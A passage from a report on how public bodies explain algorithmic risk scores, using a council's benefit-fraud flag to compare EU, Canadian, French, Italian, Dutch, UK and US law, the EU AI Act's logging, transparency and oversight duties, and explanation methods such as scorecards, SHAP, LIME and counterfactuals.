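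The demand for simplicity is in some tension with CK's wish to check the company's answer, because a clear paragraph may describe a calculation that never took place, whereas anyone who can do the sum can test a formula with its input values. The court's answer to trade secrets offers one way to check. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that an Austrian law that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a state can't fix the result of this weighing in advance.

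Both rulings concern private companies, but the GDPR's right of access also applies to public bodies. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* deals with decisions under Article 22, and the GDPR requires information about the logic "at least in those cases". It is therefore unclear what information about the logic a person can demand when an official has genuinely considered the score and made the decision. The person can still obtain the personal data the authority holds about them, including data it generated itself, such as a score.

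### The claimant asks for an explanation

The manager has closed the claim without an investigation, based on the corrected score of 0.38. The claimant learns that the council had flagged the claim and asks why. Suppose the council is in an EU country and the flag counts as an automated decision.

The council might be tempted to explain only the 0.38, because that is the right number. But the 0.67 caused the flag, so the council has to explain that calculation too. It could write:

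> Our system flagged your claim because it recorded a recent change of address, a late income report and a corrected form. All three raised the score. The change of address belonged to another person, and our software attached it to your claim by mistake. Without that change of address, the system would not have flagged your claim.

The last sentence is a counterfactual, and on its own it would not tell the claimant that the late income report had also raised the score, which the claimant might want to dispute as well. Without the late report, but with the wrong address still in place, the log-odds would have been −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.2, or a probability of 0.45. A second letter could have said, equally truthfully, that the claim would not have been flagged if the income report had been on time, but it would have left out the council's own mistake. The manager should therefore name every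 factor and say which one was wrong.

She could attach the formula for anyone who wants to check the sum. It has only three factors, so it is hardly the kind of complex formula the court had in mind, but most claimants would still need the letter.

The letter doesn't give the other person's address or the date of the move. If the claimant asks for proof of the mix-up, the council can give the two records to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the claimant may see. The manager can explain the flag in this letter only because the council kept the original inputs. If the software had overwritten the address when somebody corrected it, she would have only the score of 0.38.

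### Canada covers advice to an official

Canada's federal rules on automated decision-making apply even when an official makes the final decision. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (June 2025) explains that the directive covers a system that shows an officer a score, recommendation or summary while the officer is deciding. The guide's examples of administrative decisions include launching an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive would therefore apply when a federal system flags someone for investigation, a step for which general administrative law often requires no reasons.

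According to the Government of Canada, the directive also covers simple statistical models and systems of coded rules if they assist or replace an official's judgment. It does not cover a program that only applies an age limit written in a regulation. It covers a language model that summarises a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility, but not one that summarises a news article for colleagues. It also covers pilots once their output contributes to decisions about real clients. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute excludes it, and it would not apply to a city council.

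The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to give affected people "a meaningful explanation" of how and why they made a decision. For systems with little impact, a department could meet this requirement by publishing a general description of common results. Above that level, it had to explain the decision to the client whenever it denied a benefit or service or took regulatory action. Departments also had to keep data traceable and document the system's decisions. For higher-impact systems, a human had to make the final decision.

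The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required more training for officials as a system's impact rose. It required none at the lowest of four impact levels, documentation on the system's design and functionality at the second, and courses as well at the two highest. The training was meant to enable staff to review, explain and oversee the system. An official could complete all of it and still not see which factors had raised a particular client's score, because the directive had no separate rule on showing officials those factors.

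The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger accountability of senior staff and better testing and monitoring among the aims. The government's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed, among other changes, that departments document every human override, use the findings to correct problems, and train each employee who uses a system or makes decisions relating to it. The draft kept the duties to explain decisions to clients and to make data traceable.

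The scope is weak on retraining. A department that significantly modifies an older system has to treat it as new, but the Government of Canada does not count retraining as a significant modification if it has no significant effect on the system's analytical capabilities or functioning. If retraining raised the weight for a late income report from 0.9 to 1.3, the software would work as before, but some people just below the threshold would now be above it. Someone in the department has to judge whether that change is significant.

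### France, Italy and the Netherlands

French law is unusually specific about which factors behind a decision must be explained. Under the code on relations between the public and the administration, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the authority must also disclose, in intelligible form, how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and any weights as applied to that person, and the operations it carried out. Because the authority must state how far the algorithm contributed, the duty also covers decisions in which an official had a part.

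A French claimant could therefore ask for the figures 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, although the Court of Justice doesn't explicitly require their disclosure. But the code exempts information whose disclosure would harm the prevention or investigation of offences. An authority could invoke this exemption for a fraud score, so the right may be weakest for the kind of system in the council's case.

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that an authority can't use an algorithm as the sole basis for an individual decision if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must be able to explain to the person in detail how the system processed their data. The self-learning algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits model would have raised this problem if a French agency had used it without a human decision.

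In Italy, courts imposed similar requirements before Parliament did. After an algorithm assigned teachers to posts across the country, sometimes far from home, some of them sued. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an authority may use an algorithm but must make it knowable, including who built it, how it reaches a result and which data it treats as relevant. Article 14 of Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law, now requires public administrations to ensure that the people concerned can know how an AI system works and trace its use. Under the same article, AI may only support a decision, and the person who makes the decision keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible.

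The Italian law also requires administrations to train the people who use AI. It doesn't specify which factors or weights anyone must receive, so the courts will probably decide what "knowable" means in practice. Officials have a strong reason to ask for the factors, because under the rule on responsibility they can't blame the system for a decision they signed.

The Dutch rule came from a dispute about permits for farms and other businesses whose nitrogen emissions could damage protected nature areas. Authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen would settle there. In May 2017 the Council of State's judicial division held that the responsible ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program, completely, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise, people who wanted to challenge a permit would be unable to check how the program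 worked, while the government would know.

The AERIUS ruling protects the ability of people and groups to argue in court. This includes environmental groups, which the GDPR would not help because they are not the subject of any personal data. The Dutch Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2018 to property values that authorities calculate for tax purposes, and applied it to decisions that are only partly automated. For a benefit flag, the choices to disclose would include the 0.50 threshold and the definition of "recent", neither of which is visible in the claimant's own data.

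### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with articles that define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The new rules allow many more significant decisions to be made without a human, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health information. People affected by a solely automated decision must receive information about it and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

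Under this test, a council has a weaker case that a human was meaningfully involved if the caseworker doesn't know why the system flagged a claim. The Act doesn't explicitly require that officials be shown the factors behind a score, but it is hard to see how they could question the score without that information.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that a public body must itself know something about the system it uses. The law required the police force, which scanned faces in public places, to consider the effect on equality, but it had not done enough to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential. The court found this commercially understandable but held that the force could not delegate its legal duty to a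 supplier. Officers checked every match before acting, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to briefly explain why they denied a written request, and it lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The Constitution also protects people who could lose a benefit they already receive. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials ended welfare payments, and said that the person deciding should state the reasons and the evidence they relied on. An official who relied on a model's score would have trouble meeting these duties without knowing which factors produced it, although the duties don't explicitly cover such factors.

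Teachers in Houston tested the constitutional argument. Their school district used a private company's secret algorithm to score them from their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He reasoned that if a public agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to stop the agency's policy, not make the company reveal its trade secrets. The Court of Justice chose instead to have an independent authority or court examine the secret.

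The White House Office of Management and Budget also sets rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires stricter practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important government services. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train operators to interpret the output, and offer the people affected a human review or appeal where appropriate. Unlike French law, the memorandum doesn't give people a right to the system's parameters and weights.

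| Jurisdiction | What the citizen can obtain | What the official must receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Their own data, and for automated decisions an explanation of the procedure and principles applied | No express right to the factors |
| Canada (federal) | An account of how and why the department decided, more detailed for higher-impact systems | Training in how the system works, depending on its impact |
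| France | On request, the data, parameters and any weights applied to them, with exceptions | No express right to the factors |
| Italy | Knowledge of how the system works and traceability of its use | Training, along with sole responsibility for the decision |
| Netherlands | The choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation | No express right to the factors |
| United Kingdom | Information about solely automated decisions and a chance to contest them | Enough to make the involvement "meaningful", which the Act does not specify |
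| United States (federal) | Grounds for many refusals, and review or appeal for high-impact AI where appropriate | Training to interpret the output of high-impact AI |

None of these rules clearly gives officials a right to see the factors behind the score in the case they are deciding, though the EU AI Act addresses their role more directly. An agency's central office could prepare a good explanation whenever a citizen complains, while the caseworkers who make the decisions see only a number. This might satisfy the French duty to disclose weights. The agency would have more trouble meeting the older duty to weigh only relevant considerations, because officials must meet it before signing. The explanation would come only after a complaint, and most citizens never complain.

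## What does the EU AI Act require for systems that officials oversee?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for organisations that build and use AI systems. The European Commission's public explainer, *AI Act*, justifies the law partly on the grounds that it can be hard to find out why an AI system produced a result, for example when someone applies for a public benefit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk systems.

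Those rules divide duties between a *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses it. A council that buys a fraud model is the deployer. The council in the running example trained its own model, so it has the duties of both.

### Which public-sector systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other entries cover school admissions, recruitment, asylum applications, the dispatch of ambulances and several uses by police and courts.

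A flag for investigation probably falls under the benefits entry, because an investigation checks eligibility and can end in a demand for repayment. Unlike the entry on credit scoring, the benefits entry has no exception for detecting financial fraud. This weakens an objection the council could raise, that the flag only chooses which files to open.

The list doesn't name the screening of child maltreatment reports, which the Allegheny tool does, or the selection of tax returns for audit. The Act's preamble excludes the administrative work of tax authorities from the law enforcement entry.

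The Act also covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which excludes rules that people wrote and coded themselves. It would be risky for the council to argue that its three-factor model is too simple to count, because the model learned its weights from past claims and the definition names predictions as one type of output. The council could cite the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, which exclude some traditional uses of logistic regression as basic data processing.

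### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows four ways to qualify. A system can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a human has already completed, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, or preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make. The preamble's examples of preparation include searching files, translating documents and linking data from different sources.

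None of this helps a system that *profiles* people, which is always high-risk if its use is on the list. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR: automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The council's model uses three facts about a claimant to estimate whether the claim is wrong, so it profiles. Without this rule the exemption could release almost any risk score, because a score always prepares for a decision that someone else makes. (SCHUFA used a similar argument under the GDPR, and lost.)

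Letting the caseworker make the final decision doesn't take the council's system out of the high-risk category either. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change the system's purpose or area of use.

The software that attached somebody else's address change to the claim is harder to classify. It only links records, so if it counts as AI, its provider might call this a preparatory task. The provider would then have to document that assessment and register the system, but would not have to meet the high-risk requirements. However, the wrong link alone pushed the claim over the threshold. A provider who knows that the links feed a fraud score would struggle to show that they don't materially influence decisions. An authority could also treat the matching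 software as part of the flagging system.

The same distinction applies to language models. Translating a claimant's letter is preparation, but writing a summary that calls the claimant unreliable is evaluating a person. A council can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to a council that tells its staff to assess eligibility with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's original provider must normally hand over technical documentation and give other help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers have a reason to put that in their terms, and the council would then have to confirm that a model it can't examine meets the Act's requirements.

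### Logs of the system's functioning

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and must help people identify risks and substantial changes, track its performance after release, and monitor it in use.

On a strict reading, the article only requires the log to record how the system ran. The log for the flagged claim could state that version 2.1 of the model ran at 9:14, returned 0.67 and reported no errors, without including the three 1s behind the score. The article's special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, supports this reading. It requires the log to include the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The legislators could have required inputs and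 names for other uses too, but they did so only for this one.

The generous reading relies on the words about purpose. The council's system exists to advise on individual claims, so it functions properly only if it handles individual claims properly. The risks that logs must help identify also include risks to fundamental rights. Suppose the matching software made the same kind of mistake on 40 of the 500 claims flagged in a month. All 500 scores would look ordinary, so someone could find the 40 only if the log also held the inputs and their links to the source entries.

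Even the generous reading doesn't extend to the manager's reasons, which a system can't record automatically.

*prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard on logging from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), leans towards the strict reading. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account has to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention the official who used the advice or the person it concerned. But the standard is still a draft, and a court would not have to follow it.

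Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. If a supplier runs the software on its own servers, the council may control very few of the logs, so it needs a contract that gives it access to the rest.

Six months is short for a benefits dispute. If the claimant had first asked about the flag after eight months, a council that had deleted its logs after six and kept no other records could not have written the letter about the wrong address. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" suggest that the council should base its retention period on its deadlines for appeals and repayment demands, not on the six-month minimum. The CEN draft also supports longer retention where harm is irreversible, because it requires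 providers to plan for keeping logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. A family losing its home after a wrongly stopped payment might be an example, since the draft counts economic interference with fundamental rights as harm.

### What the provider must tell the public body

Article 13 comes closest to meeting the manager's needs. It requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to come with instructions for use that contain specified information. The table compares those instructions and a few related duties with the eight things she needs to know.

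| What the manager needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Input values, with source and date | Specifications for the input data "when appropriate", but not the values in a case |
| Target variable | The intended purpose. What the system optimises for belongs in technical documentation, which is for the authorities |
| Effect of each factor | Any capability to explain outputs, and help with interpreting them, "where applicable" |
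| What the system had no data on | Limitations of the system's performance, in general terms |
| Error rate for similar cases | Overall accuracy, and performance for particular groups "when appropriate" |
| Threshold and who set it | No express duty |
| Model version | Changes that the provider planned in advance, but not the version used in a case |
| Whether each factor is lawful | No express duty, though the provider must examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination |

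Most of what the Act requires is general information that belongs in a manual. Whether it also requires providers to explain how each factor affected a particular claim depends on how people read "where applicable". On the strict reading, a provider whose system can't explain its outputs has no explanatory capability to describe, so it could comply by delivering a red banner with a good manual.

On the generous reading, the list of instructions can't weaken the general requirement that comes before it. A deployer has to be able to interpret the output, which here is a statement about one person. A manager can learn from a manual that 0.67 is a probability and how often such scores prove right, but not that this 0.67 depends on an address change.

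The rule on disclosing error rates for particular groups has a similar weakness, because the provider first judges whether disclosure is appropriate. The Swedish employment service's BÄR was barely better than a random baseline for jobseekers with disabilities, and leaving that out seems hard to justify. But if a provider did leave out such a figure, deployers would have little reason to question its absence.

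### Understanding, interpreting and overriding

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse the output, or to stop the system. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

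*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce requirements similar to the EU's but less specific. The EU AI Act details what an overseer should be able to do, but it doesn't define when oversight is effective.

A provider who reads the article strictly might supply only a training video on automation bias and an override button. The manager could then override any claim, but she wouldn't know which ones to override. She couldn't notice that somebody else's move had raised the score, although the article expects overseers to be able to spot anomalies. For the article to have its intended effect, she needs to see at least the main factors in each case.

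That argument is strong for the council's model, because showing three contributions on a screen takes very little work. It is weaker for a complex model whose factors nobody can measure reliably. Article 14 mentions the interpretation tools "available" as an example of what to take into account, and a doubtful list of factors could mislead the manager more than a score alone.

The AI Act pays unusual attention to automation bias for a legal text. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They propose that European standards refer to research on how people work with AI, so that both providers and deployers are accountable. Context matters because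 a council caseworker who can define automation bias may still accept every flag on a day with sixty claims to clear.

Article 14 does not require the manager to record why she followed or rejected the advice. For remote biometric identification, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for benefit flags.

### The public body's own duties

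Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the article doesn't mention time, and it lets deployers organise their own resources.

This duty matters more since the 2026 amendments weakened the Act's general rule on *AI literacy*, or basic knowledge of AI. The original Act required every provider and deployer to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, because lawmakers found the old rule too burdensome, especially for small organisations. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

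A deployer must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The article doesn't explicitly require the data to be correct, but it arguably covers the mistake, because another person's address is hardly relevant to this claim. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate.

If the manager found that the matching software had made many such errors, Article 26 could require the deployer to suspend it. A deployer that has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Forty wrong addresses in a month, mostly among people with foreign names, might be reason enough, though a single one probably wouldn't be.

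To find such a pattern, the council may need data it normally shouldn't use, such as ethnic origin. The amended Act lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Previously, it allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them. Under this rule, the claimant would not have had to discover the flag by accident.

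Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most Annex III systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment describes how and how often staff will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something relevant changes.

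The Article 27 assessment would be a sensible place to explain the 0.50 threshold, but the article doesn't expressly require this. The assessment also covers the system as a whole, so a manager can't use it to judge whether the score suits the claim she is reading.

### An explanation for the person affected

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most systems listed in Annex III. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it applies when an official made the decision based on the system's output. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it.

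Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The claimant in the example would probably have no right to an explanation, because the manager closed the claim and the payments continued. If the manager had suspended the payments, the claimant could have demanded an explanation.

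How much the explanation would contain is again open to two readings. The council might answer that its system advised an investigation and that the main element of the decision was the late income report, which describes the decision but not the score. A claimant could reply that a meaningful explanation of the system's role must include why it advised an investigation, and that the address change was part of the reason. The claimant has the better argument, at least where the advice carried real weight. If the claimant is right, the council needs to have the factors behind the score when it decides.

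### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is fixed, whether or not standards are ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include every article described above except Article 86.

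Public bodies have longer to bring older systems into compliance. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date normally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* puts that deadline in August 2030, and datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the exact date as 2 August 2030.

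A council that starts using its model in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts a few weeks later has to comply at once. The first council would lose the extra time if it significantly changed the design. There could be frequent disputes over whether retraining the model on newer claims counts as a significant change, because an agency that wants to keep its extra time has a reason not to improve an old model.

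It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in Chapter IX, outside the sections that Legal 500 lists as postponed, so on the dates alone it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only for high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is among the postponed provisions. A claimant could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems, and an authority could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. For older public systems, Article 111 might delay the right further. Until a court decides, it would be unwise for a claimant to rely on Article 86 alone or for a council to assume that it has no force.

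### The standards and guidelines are unfinished

Technical standards could settle several of these questions in practice. Authorities presume that a provider meets a requirement if it follows the matching *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has formally published for this purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, on how providers manage quality.

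A single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. It now covers only logging, though AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, still cites it under a title that names all three subjects. CEN submitted the logging draft for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in May 2027. Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability suits the system's purpose and the harm it could cause, so two benefits offices could receive quite different logs from two compliant providers.

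A second part, on transparency, contains requirements and guidance mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. This part could do the most to clarify what a provider must show an official under Article 13.

The third part, on human oversight, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN's published table of contents has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, on support for interpreting them, and on testing for automation bias. Testing for this bias would go further than the awareness of it that Article 14 mentions, and would be closer to what Laux and Ruschemeier want.

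CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, sets out common logging capabilities and a shared model for the information in AI logs, for use with a risk management system. It went out for comment in November 2025, with publication planned for June 2027. The European logging draft builds on it, so a delay to the international standard could also delay the European one.

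The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due by February 2026, but the draft appeared only in May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft consists of three documents, all on classification, and that guidance on compliance will follow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

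## Which methods show the factors behind a score or ranking?

The AI Act expects officials to interpret a system's output with the tools available, so how well they can do this depends largely on those tools. An agency can choose a model that people can read directly, or it can use an opaque model, which is too complicated to follow, and add a second method that estimates which factors mattered. Researchers call these estimates *post-hoc explanations* because software produces them after the score. The methods below suit tables of facts about people, such as benefit claims, while language models need different ones.

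### Models that people can read

The council's logistic regression is readable because it adds up only three factors. A *scorecard* is simpler still, because its weights are whole numbers. The council could convert its model to a scorecard by dividing the weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 by 0.3. This would give four points for a recent address change, three for a late income report and two for a corrected form. A claim would pass the 0.50 threshold with seven points or more, and the flagged claim has nine.

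*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a scorecard that an algorithm built from criminal records to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Four of its five items add a point each, including two or more prior arrests and an age of 18 to 24. The fifth, an age of 40 or over, subtracts a point. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 1 means 50% and 4 means 95.3%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the card is a logistic regression like the council's.

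A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that a reader tries in order. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors. Anyone can see that the list treats men and women differently, so a lawyer can object before an agency uses it.

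Written as a rule list, the council's model has one rule: flag the claim if it has both a recent address change and a late income report. No other pair of factors reaches seven points. The corrected form raises the score but never changes whether the system flags a claim. If the council raised the threshold to 0.60, the form would make a difference, because the system would flag only claims with all three factors. The formula contains this information too, but few people would notice it there.

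An *additive model* replaces each fixed weight with a curve. On the council's curve for late reporting, a three-day delay might add nothing to the score and a seven-month delay might add a lot. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), these models are easy to interpret if they are simple enough, but keeping them simple can reduce their accuracy.

Some additive models also include terms for pairs of factors, such as age combined with income. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces these models learn are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. An official may therefore be unable to read a model that its supplier calls a "glass box". Koike's alternative restricts each pair to one simple bell-like shape. On six test datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as the more complicated kind.

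A manager can use a readable model to see how the system would treat any claim, including claims she has not seen yet, but she can't use it to find out whether the input data are correct or why past cases produced these weights.

### Shapley attributions

An *attribution* is a number measuring how much a factor moved the output away from a chosen reference point. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method for calculating attributions. SHAP uses a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players, with the factors as the players.

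Dividing the credit is difficult because a factor's contribution can depend on which other factors have already been added. The council's model gives an empty claim a probability of 12%. Adding the address change first raises this to 31%, a gain of 19 percentage points, but adding it last raises the probability from 38% to 67%, a gain of 29 points. The Shapley method averages the gains over every possible order, which gives the address change about 25 points. The late report gets 18 points and the corrected form 12, so the three together account for the whole rise from 12% to 67%.

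The general formula for the attribution of factor *i* is:

attribution of *i* = sum over all groups *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of factors, *S* is any group of factors without *i*, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the factors in *S*. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. With three factors, this share is one third for the empty group, one sixth for each single factor and one third for the pair.

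Lundberg and Lee prove that this formula is the only one in its class of methods that satisfies three conditions. The attributions must add up exactly to the output, an absent factor must get an attribution of zero, and a factor's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before.

The proof leaves open what it means to withhold a factor from the model. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases, called the reference data. To simplify the calculation, the software often treats the factors as independent. If people who move house also tend to report income late, the software then averages over combinations that rarely occur.

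The council's model needs no averaging over orders if it works in log-odds, because its factors simply add up. With independent factors, the attribution is then the weight multiplied by the difference between the claim's value and the average value. Suppose 20% of all claims have a recent address change, 30% a late income report and 25% a corrected form. The base, which is the average log-odds, is:

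−2.0 + 1.2 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.25 = −1.34

The address change contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.96, the late report 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 and the corrected form 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Adding these to the base gives 0.70, the log-odds of the flagged claim.

These numbers show why this claim scored higher than an average one. They also give a manager reason to check the address first, and that check could reveal that the move was somebody else's. The attribution of 0.96 would still be faithful, because the model did use that address.

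Now suppose the software compares the claim only with other late reporters, while the other averages stay the same. The average for late reporting is then 1, so its attribution is 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0. The base rises to −0.71. The model and the claim haven't changed, and the base and attributions still add up to 0.70.

| Factor | Attribution, compared with all claims | Attribution, compared with late reporters | Score without the factor | Would the flag disappear? |
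|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent address change | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Late income report | 0.63 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Corrected form | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.525 | No |

Each set of attributions is correct for its own reference group. A manager who sees the 0 without knowing the reference group could easily conclude that late reporting played no part, so the screen has to show which group was used.

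For a ranking, the useful comparison is with another claim on the list. A claim with an address change and a late report but no corrected form has log-odds of 0.1, which is 0.6 less than the flagged claim. The corrected form therefore determines which of the two the investigators open first, but doesn't affect whether the system flags either of them. If the investigators have time for 20 claims, someone asking why a claim was included needs a comparison with the one ranked 21st.

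### Local surrogate models

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single case. The standard method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many altered copies of a claim and runs each through the complicated model. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original.

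LIME's numbers show a manager which way the score would move if a fact about the claim changed slightly. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that these numbers are slopes and don't measure contributions. On the council's model, a good local surrogate in log-odds would recover the weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6. For a claimant who reported income on time, the slope for late reporting would still be 0.9, but the Shapley attribution would be 0.9 × (0 − 0.30) = −0.27, because reporting on time lowered the score relative to the average.

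A local surrogate reveals little about how the model treats cases far from the one being explained, and someone has to decide which cases count as near. The user also chooses how many factors the surrogate includes, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, so the contributions it gives each factor may not sum to the model's output.

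### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, like the last sentence of the council's letter to the claimant, shows the manager what would have to be different for the system not to flag the claim. Removing either the address change or the late report would be enough, as the table shows.

A counterfactual explanation of the flag would omit the corrected form, even though the form raised the score. It also doesn't show whether the claimant could make the change it describes. Nobody can undo a house move, so an explanation based on one helps with checking the record but gives the claimant no useful advice.

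Larger models have far more counterfactuals to choose from. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, used the German Credit Dataset, a standard test set with 20 facts about each loan applicant. With an ordinary opaque model, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of a typical applicant's counterfactuals from one model still worked on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision.

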